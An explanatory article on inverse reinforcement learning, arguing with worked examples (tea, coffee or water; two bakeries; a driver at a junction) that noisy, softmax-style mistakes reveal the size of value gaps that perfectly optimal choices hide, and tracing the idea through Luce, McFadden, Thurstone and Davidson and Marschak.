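# Why imperfect choices can reveal more about a person's values than perfect ones

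## What does it mean to infer values from choices?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that aims to infer what a person, animal or machine values from its behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, a number for how good each step or outcome is, and an algorithm learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. IRL starts with recorded behavior and looks for the reward behind it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates it as finding the reward function an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behavior and of what it senses, plus a model of its surroundings. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Russell, 2000) presents three methods for doing this. The person or system being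 observed is usually called the demonstrator.

Inferring rewards from choices is useful partly because rewards are hard to write by hand. In chess, a win can score 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, but nobody has a comparable formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two standard examples that Rawat and Rust (2026) use in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

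Copying what the travelers did only works in situations that somebody has already been in. If a bridge closes, a record of a driver's past turns is of little use, but an observer who knows how the driver weighs minutes against hills can work out a new route. Economists infer preferences from purchases for the same reason, and were doing so well before IRL had a name. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars had been high for so long that there was hardly any record of how buyers respond to a lower one. Economists used purchases under the old tax to estimate what Danes want from cars, then computed what they would buy under a new one.

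### Rewards, policies and action values

Researchers usually describe the demonstrator's world as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of situations, called states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. If someone always takes the same action in a given state, their policy gives that action probability 1.

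The reward for a step is often a poor guide to whether the step was a good idea, since the step also determines what comes next. The quantity that matters for a choice is the action value, or Q-value: the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking a given action in a given situation. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ],

where E is an average over the situations s′ that might follow, R is the reward for the step, and V(s′) is the total expected from s′ onward. The standard version assumes that the demonstrator acts as well as possible from s′ on.

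Suppose a driver dislikes only the length of a trip, so every minute carries a reward of −1. At a junction, the left turn leads to a two-minute street and then a ten-minute jam. The right turn leads to a five-minute street and then four minutes of clear road. The immediate rewards of −2 and −5 favor left, but the action values, ignoring the discount, are −12 and −9 and favor right. The difference between two action values in the same situation is the value gap, which here is 3 in favor of right. An observer at the junction sees only which way the car turns, not the rewards or action values.

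A reward function is identifiable from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it. Assuming unlimited data sets aside the problem of small samples and leaves only the ambiguity that more data cannot resolve. As Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, no number of demonstrations can separate two reward functions that lead to exactly the same behavior. The feasible reward set contains all the reward functions compatible with the observed behavior.

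Ramachandran and Amir give a small example with four situations, in which the demonstrator keeps steering back to one of them, s₁. A high reward at s₁ would explain this, but so would a high reward at s₂ or s₃, because the action the demonstrator takes at s₁ leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each.

Skalse and colleagues point out that this kind of ambiguity can be harmless. An observer who only wants to know the best thing to do can accept a large feasible set, provided that every reward in it recommends the same actions. Other uses require more information about the reward. The most important distinction here is between ordinal information, which covers only which option is better, and cardinal information, which also covers how large the differences are. For example, the finishing order of a race is ordinal and the finishing times are cardinal, so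 someone who knows only the order can't work out the times.

### Two demonstrators

To infer reward from behavior, an observer has to assume something about how the demonstrator chooses actions given that reward. Ng and Russell assumed an optimal demonstrator, who takes only actions with the highest action value. Under this assumption, the driver at the junction would always turn right. If several actions tie for the highest value, any mixture of them is optimal.

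People do not behave like this. They make mistakes, and they have limited information and limited time to think, which is why many later algorithms assume something looser. The softmax demonstrator, also known as Boltzmann-rational, takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), the exponential of β times its action value. Written out so that the probabilities add up to 1, and leaving out the situation s because it is the same for every option,

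π(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / [ exp(βQ(a₁)) + exp(βQ(a₂)) + … ],

with one term in the denominator for every available action. Every action has some chance, equally good actions have equal chances, and better actions have better chances. For the rest of the discussion, a mistake is any choice of an action whose value falls short of the best available.

The number β is the inverse temperature, a name from physics, and it controls how strongly choices follow value. Here is the driver at the junction, with the value gap fixed at 3 minutes:

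| β | Turns right (better) | Turns left (worse) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 57.4% | 42.6% |
| 0.5 | 81.8% | 18.2% |
| 1 | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 99.75% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 99.99997% | 0.00003% |

At β = 0 the values drop out of the formula, and the driver is as likely to take one route as the other. At β = 5 the driver takes a wrong turn about once in three million trips, and in practice nobody could distinguish this driver from the optimal one. As β grows without limit, the driver's choices approach those of the optimal demonstrator. The value of β only has meaning relative to the units of reward. If rewards were counted in seconds instead of minutes, the same driver would have a β sixty times smaller.

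(Notation varies a good deal between authors. Ramachandran and Amir write α for this quantity and describe it as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. Rawat and Rust write σ for the amount of noise, which is 1/β, and keep the letter β for the discount rate.)

### Where the softmax rule comes from

There is an old argument for the exponential. In the 1950s the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a condition on how choice probabilities should change with the menu. Suppose that over many lunches someone picks soup 60 percent of the time, salad 30 percent and a sandwich 10 percent. Luce's choice axiom requires that the chance of picking soup from the full menu (0.6) equal the chance of picking either soup or salad from the full menu (0.9) times the chance of picking soup when only those two are on offer. That last chance must then be two thirds, so when the canteen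 runs out of sandwiches, the person still picks soup twice as often as salad. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, show that the axiom is equivalent to requiring that the odds of one option against another not depend on what else is available.

Luce proved that the choice axiom holds and every option has some chance of being chosen over every other if and only if each option a has a number α(a) such that the probability of choosing it is proportional to exp(α(a)). An optimal demonstrator fails the second condition, called positivity. For example, a person who has soup every day satisfies the choice axiom, but differs from a softmax demonstrator because they never pick the worse options.

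The theorem guarantees that some numbers α exist, but IRL also needs those numbers to be the person's values multiplied by β. One defense of this assumption comes from an economic model that Daniel McFadden published in 1973 and Rust later extended to sequences of decisions. In the model, each option's worth to the chooser has a stable part, which the observer wants to know, and a passing part that only the chooser can see, such as a sore throat that makes soup unusually attractive today. The chooser always takes the option with the highest total worth. If the passing parts are independent draws from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choices look random from outside and their probabilities follow the softmax formula exactly. When someone passes over the option with the highest stable worth, in this model the choice reflects reasons the observer can't see, while reward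 learning mostly treats it as an error. An observer who has only the choice frequencies cannot tell which explanation is right, because both give the same formula.

The Luce choice rule, also called softmax, appears in several fields under different names. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, trace its use in economics, where it is called the multinomial logit model, and in game theory, neuroscience and cognitive psychology. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) used it in reward learning to avoid assuming that the expert was infallible. They multiplied the softmax probabilities of all the observed actions and applied Bayes' rule, which gives a probability for every candidate reward instead of a single answer.

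A year later, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential to whole paths instead of single actions, and fitted the result to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them begin with the same turn. A softmax over paths gives each route a third of the traffic. A softmax over actions splits the traffic evenly at the first turn, so the route that starts differently gets half and the other two get a quarter each. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, adapted the approach to worlds where actions have uncertain outcomes. Their version returns to a softmax over actions, but its action values account for the demonstrator also choosing later actions by softmax. All these versions give the same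 probabilities for a single choice with nothing after it.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call the softmax rule the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. It is popular in large part because it is convenient. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect this assumption about people to be wrong to some degree in almost any real application.

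### Tea, coffee or water

A single choice is enough to compare the two demonstrators. Each morning a person chooses tea, coffee or water. Today's drink has no effect on tomorrow's options, so the action value of each drink is just its reward. There are two possibilities for what those rewards are:

| | Tea | Coffee | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Case B | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In both cases, tea ranks first, coffee second and water last, and the gap between tea and water is 3. The cases differ only in the cardinal value of coffee, which is close behind tea in case A and closer to water in case B.

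The difference between the two cases can matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf. Suppose a friend offers to fetch the drink. The kiosk downstairs always has coffee. The café across the road has tea on half of all days and only water on the rest, which makes it worth 1.5 on average in both cases. In case A coffee is worth 2, so the friend should go to the kiosk. In case B coffee is worth 1, so the friend should cross the road. The ranking is the same in both cases, so a friend who knows only the ranking can't decide.

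An observer in the kitchen can watch for as many mornings as necessary, but cannot ask questions or change the options. The observer knows that the demonstrator's values are those of either case A or case B, and knows whether the demonstrator is optimal or softmax with β = 1. Can the observer tell A from B?

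## Why does perfect behavior hide how much better the best option is?

If the demonstrator is optimal, the observer in the kitchen can't tell case A from case B. Tea has the highest action value in both cases, so the demonstrator drinks tea on all 1,000 mornings in both. Under Bayes' rule, an observer shifts toward whichever case makes the observations more probable, but here their probability is 1 in both cases. An observer who starts at 50:50 therefore stays at 50:50, however many mornings they watch.

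Each cup of tea establishes only two inequalities:

Q(tea) ≥ Q(coffee) and Q(tea) ≥ Q(water).

The value gap between tea and coffee is 1 in case A and 2 in case B. Both satisfy the inequalities, and a gap of 0.001 or 1,000 would too, because an optimal demonstrator's choices depend on the sign of the gap but not its size. The second morning produces the same two inequalities.

Always choosing the best option from the same menu doesn't even reveal a person's full ranking. If someone picks tea over coffee and water every morning, an observer can't tell whether they prefer coffee to water without seeing them choose when there is no tea. Watching the person choose from every possible menu would complete the ranking, but it still wouldn't show how much they prefer one drink to another.

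### The feasible reward set

In a task with many situations, the same reasoning gives an inequality for every alternative action in every situation the demonstrator visits. If the demonstrator is optimal, the feasible reward set contains every reward that satisfies all of these inequalities. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) note in *Reward Compatibility* that this set contains infinitely many rewards however many demonstrations the observer collects.

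*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a recipe that generates every reward in the set when the demonstrator's whole policy is known. Adapted to a task with a discount rate, the recipe is

R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − G(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in situation s. V can be any number for each situation. G has to be zero for the actions the demonstrator takes, and can be any number from zero upward for the others. Putting this reward into the definition of the action value gives Q(s, a) = V(s) − G(s, a), so G is exactly the value gap between the best action and action a. In other words, the value gaps are free choices in the recipe, as long as none is negative. The driver at the junction would always turn right whether the gap was 3, 0.01 or 300. (V is free as well, which is a separate ambiguity that affects tasks with more than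 one step.)

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) also describe the set geometrically, as a slice of a cone, which is a shape that stays the same when every reward in it is multiplied by the same positive number. In the drinks example, a reward function is a list of three numbers, or a point in three-dimensional space. Suppose the observer knows only that each number is between 0 and 3, so the possibilities form a cube. By symmetry, tea is the best drink in a third of the cube. The observer therefore rules out two thirds of the possibilities on the first morning and nothing more on later mornings.

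The inequalities also allow the reward that is zero everywhere. If nothing matters to the person, every drink is worth 0, and tea is as good a choice as any. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. They treat it as a key issue for all three of their methods. Kim and colleagues exclude the zero reward by requiring all rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. But this still allows a reward that is the same for every action in every situation, which also can't be used to tell good behavior from bad.

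To address this, Ng and Russell used a heuristic that chooses the reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. If drinks can be worth between 0 and 3, this would give tea 3, coffee 0 and water 0. That is more useful than giving every drink 0, but the gap of 3 between tea and coffee comes from the heuristic and is wrong in both case A and case B.

The observer lacks an upper limit on the gap, and an imperfect demonstrator can sometimes provide one. Suppose a housemate with the same tastes always drinks coffee, and the observer knows that the housemate loses at most 1.5 a morning by doing so. Then the gap between tea and coffee is at most 1.5, which rules out case B. The observer does need some way to learn the figure of 1.5, though. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that adding suboptimal demonstrators can shrink the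 feasible set significantly.

### When the missing gap matters

The gap doesn't matter when the friend can just hand over a cup of tea, but it does when the friend has to choose between a sure second-best option and a chance of the best one, as with the kiosk and the café. Even after watching a perfect demonstrator for years, the friend would have no basis for making that choice.

Whether the friend needs to know the gap depends on the odds. If the café has tea with probability p, going there is worth 3p. Coffee is worth 2 in case A and 1 in case B, so it is the better choice when p is below 2/3 in case A and below 1/3 in case B. A friend who knows that the café nearly always has tea, or hardly ever does, can therefore choose correctly without knowing the gap. But when p is between 1/3 and 2/3, coffee is better in case A and the café is better in case B. A person who chose between such gambles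 in front of the observer would reveal the gap directly, but the demonstrator in the kitchen never has to make such a choice. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that knowing only how the options rank is not enough to find the best policy when actions have uncertain outcomes.

The friend still has to choose between the kiosk and the café. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing ways of acting on a feasible set by how optimistic they are. Some methods pick any reward in the set and act on it. More cautious ones minimize the worst loss under any reward in the set, and others minimize the average loss under some weighting of the rewards. None of these methods helps the friend choose, because a wrong guess loses 0.5 either way. Both places have the same worst loss (0.5) and, with equal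 weights, the same average loss (0.25).

In less symmetrical problems, averaging over the possible rewards would give an answer, but that answer would depend on how the rewards are weighted. Ramachandran and Amir had suggested weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally. Lazzati and Metelli show that equal weights aren't neutral, because they make some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any behavior.

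### When optimal behavior carries no information at all

Chan and colleagues prove that the problem can be worse than in the drinks example. They construct a task in which an optimal demonstrator reveals nothing about an unknown reward, even though a helper needs to know that reward to act well once the dynamics (the chances of each action leading to each outcome) change.

Two bakeries can illustrate their abstract construction. A certain pastry is worth θ to a person, and the observer knows only that θ is a whole number from 1 to N, with all values equally likely. The near bakery always has the pastry, so going there is worth θ. The far one never does, so going there is a wasted trip, worth −1. Since θ is at least 1, a person who chooses optimally always goes to the near bakery, whatever θ is.

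Then the near bakery stops making the pastry, so a trip there is worth 0. The far bakery starts to stock it on some days, with probability 2/(2i + 1), where i is a whole number from 1 to N that labels the possible new arrangements. A trip to the far bakery is now worth

θ × 2/(2i + 1) − (2i − 1)/(2i + 1) = (2θ − 2i + 1)/(2i + 1).

This is positive when θ is at least i and negative otherwise. Here is the value of a trip to the far bakery when N is 4:

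| Arrangement | Chance of pastry | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 | θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 1 | 66.7% | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| i = 2 | 40.0% | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| i = 3 | 28.6% | −0.43 | −0.14 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| i = 4 | 22.2% | −0.56 | −0.33 | −0.11 | 0.11 |

The helper should go to the far bakery wherever the number is positive. Each column has a different pattern of signs, so the helper must know θ exactly to choose correctly in all four arrangements. Identifying one of four equally likely values takes two bits of information, and the optimal demonstrator supplies none. A softmax demonstrator would occasionally have walked to the far bakery under the old arrangement, less often the more the pastry was worth. Each θ leads to a different policy, so unlimited data from this demonstrator would supply both bits.

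This proves that such tasks exist but doesn't show that they are common. The result depends heavily on two features of the construction. First, the helper faces more than one new arrangement. With only one, it would just need to know whether θ is at least i. Second, the observer starts out knowing everything about the reward except one number. If the penalty for a wasted trip were also unknown, even the softmax demonstrator's choices would reveal only the sum of θ and that penalty, and the helper could still go wrong.

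The same paper has an example that was not designed to hide preferences, in which a simulated driver merges into a lane between two other cars. Chan and colleagues gave the driver one of four possible weights on keeping to a target speed and measured how much an observer could learn about the weight. The most far-sighted driver they simulated merged in almost the same way under all four, so the observer gained only 0.004 of the about 1.39 units of information needed to identify the weight. This result covers only one maneuver in a simulator.

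### Copying the demonstrator instead

These difficulties all come from wanting to use the reward in a new setting. To repeat the behavior in the same setting, we don't need to know the size of the gaps between options, and a perfect demonstrator is the best one to copy, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. For example, someone who makes the person's drink every morning in the same kitchen only needs to know that it should be tea.

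Skalse and colleagues make this precise for an optimal demonstrator who takes each action tied for best some of the time, and an observer who knows the whole policy. The rewards that fit this policy are exactly the ones with the same optimal policies as the true reward. The observer can pick any of them, plan with it in the same environment, and do as well as the demonstrator. The assumption about ties also rules out the zero reward, because all actions would tie for a person who cared about nothing, so that person would sometimes drink water. The value gaps must now be greater than zero, but they can still be any size.

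A system can also copy a demonstrator without inferring the reward. In behavior cloning, it learns to predict what the demonstrator does in each situation and then does the same. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) derives upper limits on how much reward the copy loses compared with the demonstrator, assuming the system can represent the demonstrator's policy. With n demonstrations, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, but generally only in proportion to 1/√n if the demonstrator chooses at random. A hundred times as many demonstrations would therefore make the limit 100 times smaller for the consistent demonstrator, but only 10 times smaller for the random one.

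The slower rate comes from a term that depends on how much the values of the demonstrator's chosen actions vary. This term is generally nonzero for a softmax demonstrator, but it vanishes for an optimal one, because all the actions it chooses in a given situation have the same value, even when several tie for best. A faithful copy of a softmax demonstrator is slower to learn and also repeats the demonstrator's mistakes.

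Even when the goal is only to copy an expert, perfect demonstrations lack examples of recovery. A robot that copies the expert almost perfectly will still drift slightly off the expert's path, into situations the expert never encountered, where its next error may be larger. In some tasks with continuous movement, these errors grow exponentially with the length of the task for any algorithm that learns only from the expert's normal runs. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyze a simple fix: add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations so that the data include corrections. On HalfCheetah, a standard simulated running robot, enough noise improved the copies about as much as more elaborate methods that repeatedly consult the expert. The copier learns to recover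 from the resulting slips, but an observer can't use their frequency to measure how much better one option is than another, because the experimenter sets the amount of noise and serious slips are as frequent as minor ones.

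## How do the frequencies of mistakes reveal value gaps?

A softmax demonstrator makes small mistakes more often than serious ones, and the softmax formula fixes how much more often. Consider two actions, a and b, in the same situation. Their probabilities are

π(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / S and π(b) = exp(βQ(b)) / S,

where S is the sum of the exponentials for all the available actions. S depends on the value of everything on the menu, so one probability alone isn't enough to work out a value. But S is the same for both actions, and dividing one probability by the other removes it:

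π(a) / π(b) = exp(βQ(a)) / exp(βQ(b)) = exp(β[Q(a) − Q(b)]).

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

log[π(a) / π(b)] = β[Q(a) − Q(b)].

The left side is the log-odds of a against b, which an observer can estimate by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action. The right side is the value gap multiplied by β, so an observer who knows β can divide by it to get the gap.

Each extra unit of value gap multiplies the odds of taking the better action over the worse one by the same factor, exp(β). When β is 1, the demonstrator takes the better action about 2.7 times as often as the worse one if the gap is 1, 7.4 times as often if it is 2, and 20 times as often if it is 3. An optimal demonstrator never takes the worse action, so the odds are infinite whether the gap is 1 or 3.

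### Telling case A from case B

The observer in the kitchen can now answer the question about tea, coffee and water. With β = 1, a softmax demonstrator's choices over 1,000 mornings would be roughly as follows:

| | Tea | Coffee | Water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: exp(value) | 20.1 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 28.5 |
| Case A: mornings | 705 | 260 | 35 | 1,000 |
| Case B: exp(value) | 20.1 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 23.8 |
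| Case B: mornings | 844 | 114 | 42 | 1,000 |

These are average counts, and any real run of 1,000 mornings would differ from them a little by chance. The observer recovers the gaps by taking logarithms of the ratios of these counts. In case A, the gap between tea and coffee is log(705/260) = 1.00, and the gap between coffee and water is log(260/35) = 2.01. In case B, the same calculations give 2.00 and 1.00. The small error in case A comes from rounding to whole mornings.

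The ratio of tea to water is about 20 to 1 in both cases, because the gap between them is 3 in both. The cases differ only in how often the demonstrator chooses coffee relative to the other two drinks. For an observer who starts at 50:50, a single cup of coffee raises the probability of case A to 69 percent, because coffee is more than twice as likely in case A as in case B. A cup of tea or water raises the probability of case B to 54 percent. With the optimal demonstrator, the observer stayed at 50:50 no matter how many choices they saw.

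Once the observer knows which case is true, the friend knows to go to the kiosk in case A and the café in case B.

### Differences but not levels

If every drink were worth 100 more, each exponential would be exp(100β) times larger, but so would their sum, so every probability would stay the same. The values 3, 2 and 0 therefore lead to the same behavior as 103, 102 and 100, or as 0, −1 and −3. The observer can't tell whether the person loves all three drinks or is settling for the least bad one.

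Adding 100 to the value of every drink doesn't affect the friend's choice between the kiosk and the café, because both trips become worth 100 more. It would matter if the friend were deciding whether to fetch a drink at all. The person was never offered the option of no drink, so the observer can't tell how its value compares with the values of the drinks. If it had been an option, the person would sometimes have chosen it, and how often they did would have shown that relative value.

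### A proof with two actions

Chan and colleagues prove how large the difference between the two demonstrators can be, using a simpler version of the bakery task with one situation and two actions. The first action gives a reward of θ, again a whole number from 1 to N, and the second gives 0. As with the bakeries, the optimal demonstrator's choices reveal nothing about θ.

The softmax demonstrator takes the first action with probability

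π(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)).

(The same situation comes up again after every choice, so both action values also include the value of continuing. That part is equal for the two actions and cancels.) For any β above zero, this probability rises with θ, so no two values of θ lead to the same policy. Someone who knows the policy can calculate θ exactly:

θ = (1/β) × log[π(first) / π(second)].

Chan and colleagues express this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Before seeing the policy, the observer's uncertainty about θ is log N. Seeing the softmax policy removes all of it, so the mutual information between θ and the policy is log N, the maximum possible, while for the optimal policy it is 0. With a million possible rewards, log N is about 20 bits. Since N can be arbitrarily large, the softmax policy can be more informative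 by any amount.

The proposition is about the whole policy, meaning the exact probability of each action, and an observer needs unlimited data to learn those probabilities. With β = 1, the demonstrator takes the worse action 27 percent of the time if θ is 1, and 1.8 percent of the time if θ is 4. If θ is 10, this happens about once in 22,000 choices, and if θ is 11, about once in 60,000. If θ is 100, it happens about once in 3 × 10⁴³ choices, so in practice nobody could watch enough choices to distinguish this demonstrator from an optimal one.

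An example from the same paper shows the effect in a task with several steps. A simulated person crosses a 5 × 5 grid of slippery ice, where one move in five goes sideways. Falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10, and two cells contain rewards. Chan and colleagues compare a version where both rewards are 1 with one where both are 4. An optimal demonstrator behaves identically in the two versions, but a softmax demonstrator behaves more like the optimal one when the rewards are 4, because the value gaps are larger. An observer could therefore tell from the softmax demonstrator's mistakes how large the rewards were.

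### Measuring with one bit

The same mechanism works outside the study of choice, wherever a measurement records only whether a number is positive or negative. For example, a balance might have a single light that comes on when the left pan is heavier. The light is always on whether the left pan is heavier by 1 gram or by 2, so you can't tell from the light which it is.

In a drafty room, the air pushes the balance's pans up and down at random. The light sometimes goes off, but less often when the difference is 2 grams than when it is 1 gram, because only the stronger gusts can overcome the larger difference. With the right amount of draft, the light is on 73 percent of the time for 1 gram and 88 percent for 2 grams. Someone who knows how strong the drafts are can work backward from the percentage to the difference in weight. This only works if the drafts are strong enough. If they never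 pushed harder than half a gram, the light would stay on in both cases.

In symbols, let M be the unknown number and ε the noise. The observer sees a plus when M + ε is at least zero, so the probability of a plus is

f(M) = P(ε ≥ −M).

Without noise, the frequency f of choosing tea over coffee jumps from 0 to 1 where the scaled value gap M is 0, and is flat everywhere else. With noise that can take any value, f always rises with M, so each frequency corresponds to exactly one M. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, f(M) is exp(M) / (1 + exp(M)). This is the softmax rule for two options, with M equal to β times the value gap. McFadden's economic model gives the same result because the difference between two independent Gumbel draws has a logistic distribution. Each choice between tea and coffee is therefore a one-bit measurement of the value gap, with noise from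 sore throats and other passing influences.

In *1-Bit Matrix Completion*, Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012) study a harder version of this problem. A large table contains a number for how much each viewer likes each film. The observer sees only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for some of the entries and wants to recover the numbers. To make this possible, Davenport and colleagues assume that the table has low rank, which means that a few traits of the viewers and films determine every entry. In the simplest case, each viewer and each film has a single number, and each entry is the product of the two.

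Without noise, the problem is ill-posed, meaning the data don't determine an answer. For example, suppose two viewers have the numbers 1 and 2, and two films have the numbers 3 and −1. Multiplying them gives entries of 3 and −1 for the first viewer and 6 and −2 for the second. If the viewers' numbers were instead 5 and 1 and the films' were 0.1 and −2, the entries would be 0.5 and −10 for the first viewer and 0.1 and −2 for the second. In both tables, both viewers give the first film a thumbs-up and the second a thumbs-down. The problem remains ill-posed even if the observer sees the sign of every entry and knows the table's overall scale.

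Random noise of a suitable kind makes the problem well-posed. Davenport and colleagues call this a dithering effect, after the engineering practice of adding noise to a signal before rounding it so that fine detail survives on average. They show that under certain conditions the noisy signs can be as good as the actual numbers for recovering the table. In an experiment with film ratings from 1 to 5, they reduced each rating to a single bit, and their method still did significantly better than a standard one that used the full ratings.

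In this setting, the observer sees each entry at most once and so never has a frequency for any single viewer and film. The shared traits let the observer pool data from many entries instead. For a table with d rows, d columns and rank r, the number of thumbs needed is roughly proportional to r × d, which can be far smaller than d × d, the number of entries. Someone observing human behavior may likewise not need to see the same choice repeated many times, if they know how the values in different situations are related.

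Davenport and colleagues must limit how large the entries can be. If an entry is enormous compared with the noise, its sign is practically certain, and the observer is in the same position as someone watching the demonstrator with θ = 100. They can drop the limit if they only want to estimate the probability of each thumbs-up, because a gap of 50 and a gap of 100 lead to almost the same predictions.

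### Thurstone's scale

Long before research on reward learning, psychologists used inconsistent judgments to measure how people value things. Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* described how to build a scale for qualities with no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. A judge compares two specimens many times and does not always prefer the same one. Thurstone supposed that the excellence the judge perceives in each specimen varies between comparisons around a typical level. The judge usually prefers the better specimen, but when the two levels are close, these variations often reverse the preference.

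Thurstone took the fluctuations to follow a normal distribution. In the simplest version of the method, they are also independent and equally large for every specimen. The gap between two specimens is then

gap = 1.41 × x × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the fluctuations and x is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the winning percentage in a normal distribution. If one specimen wins 71 percent of the comparisons, x is 0.55 and the gap is 0.78σ. If it wins 95 percent, x is 1.64 and the gap is 2.3σ. As with softmax, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The unit is arbitrary too, and Thurstone set it equal to the size of the fluctuations.

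In the full version, each specimen can have its own amount of fluctuation, and the fluctuations of two compared specimens can be correlated. For example, a judge in a generous mood might see more merit in both. If every pair could have a different correlation, there would always be more unknowns than observed percentages, and so no unique solution. Thurstone therefore assumed one correlation for the whole series. With five specimens, this gives ten percentages and nine unknowns, which makes a solution possible.

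Equal frequencies may not mean equal gaps in value if judges' impressions fluctuate more for some items than for others. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, also from 1927, gives an example with three handwriting specimens. Judges prefer B to A 71 percent of the time and C to B just as often, so the two gaps appear equal. But their impressions of B vary 1.5 times as much as their impressions of A, and their impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as those of B. The gap between B and C is therefore 1.5 times as large as the gap between A and B. The larger gap doesn't produce a higher percentage because the judges' impressions of C vary more.

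The equal-fluctuation assumption is built into softmax, because β is the same for every option. If the coffee in the kitchen were excellent on some days and burnt on others, the person would pick it over tea more often than we would expect from the average gap. An observer using the log-odds formula would then underestimate the gap between coffee and tea.

Thurstone acknowledged that the normal curve was part of the scale's definition, and believed that experiments could test whether another curve fitted the percentages better. Showing that the normal curve fits best would, in Thurstone's view, be perhaps the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement, but Thurstone had not shown this.

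### Utility from choice probabilities

Economists were slower to accept that choices could measure anything beyond a ranking. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) describes ordinalism as the dominant view of the early twentieth century. Ordinalists held that utility numbers only represent preferences, which only rank the options, and that an observer can learn only this ranking from choices. In 1935 the economist Roy Allen wrote that an assumption about the intensity of preferences "cannot be expressed in terms of the individual's acts of choice", and he thought only introspection or questioning could support it. He was right about an optimal demonstrator who always faces the same menu, but not about one whose choices vary.

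A year later, the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen considered a consumer who hesitates between two options and chooses between them several times. He defined the probability that the consumer would judge the first to be better. *Probabilising the consumer* (Lenfant, 2018) recounts that economists almost never mentioned this work before 1950. In the 1950s, the economist Jacob Marschak and several collaborators tried to find out whether such probabilities could support a cardinal measure of utility.

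One result was Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*. Write P(a, b) for the probability that a person picks a when the choice is between a and b. Davidson and Marschak call u a utility function if, for all options a, b, c and d,

P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

The larger the value gap, the more often the person must choose the higher-valued option, but the definition doesn't specify the exact curve relating gap to frequency. Softmax and the simplest version of Thurstone's method are both special cases.

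This weaker assumption is enough to tell case A from case B. Suppose the kitchen offers only two drinks at a time. In case A the person picks tea over coffee 73 percent of the time and coffee over water 88 percent of the time. The gap between coffee and water must therefore be larger than the gap between tea and coffee, so coffee is above the midpoint between tea and water. In case B the percentages are swapped, so coffee is below the midpoint. The observer can draw both conclusions without using the exponential or even the value of β.

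With only three drinks, though, the observer can't tell how far above the midpoint coffee is. Davidson and Marschak need a much richer set of options to measure this exactly. Suppose the kitchen also had tea of every strength, from perfect down to plain water. One of these strengths would lose to perfect tea exactly as often as it beat water, so its value would be halfway between them. The observer could then find the strength halfway between that one and perfect tea, and so on, until the marks on the scale were as close together as needed. The observer would then measure the coffee by finding the strength of tea that beats it exactly half the time.

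For this to work, the probabilities must meet a main requirement that Davidson and Marschak call the quadruple condition: if P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d). For example, if tea beats coffee at least as often as juice beats water, then tea must beat juice at least as often as coffee beats water. Any utility function in their sense implies this condition, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) can be rearranged as u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). They prove the converse for rich enough sets of options. The resulting utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

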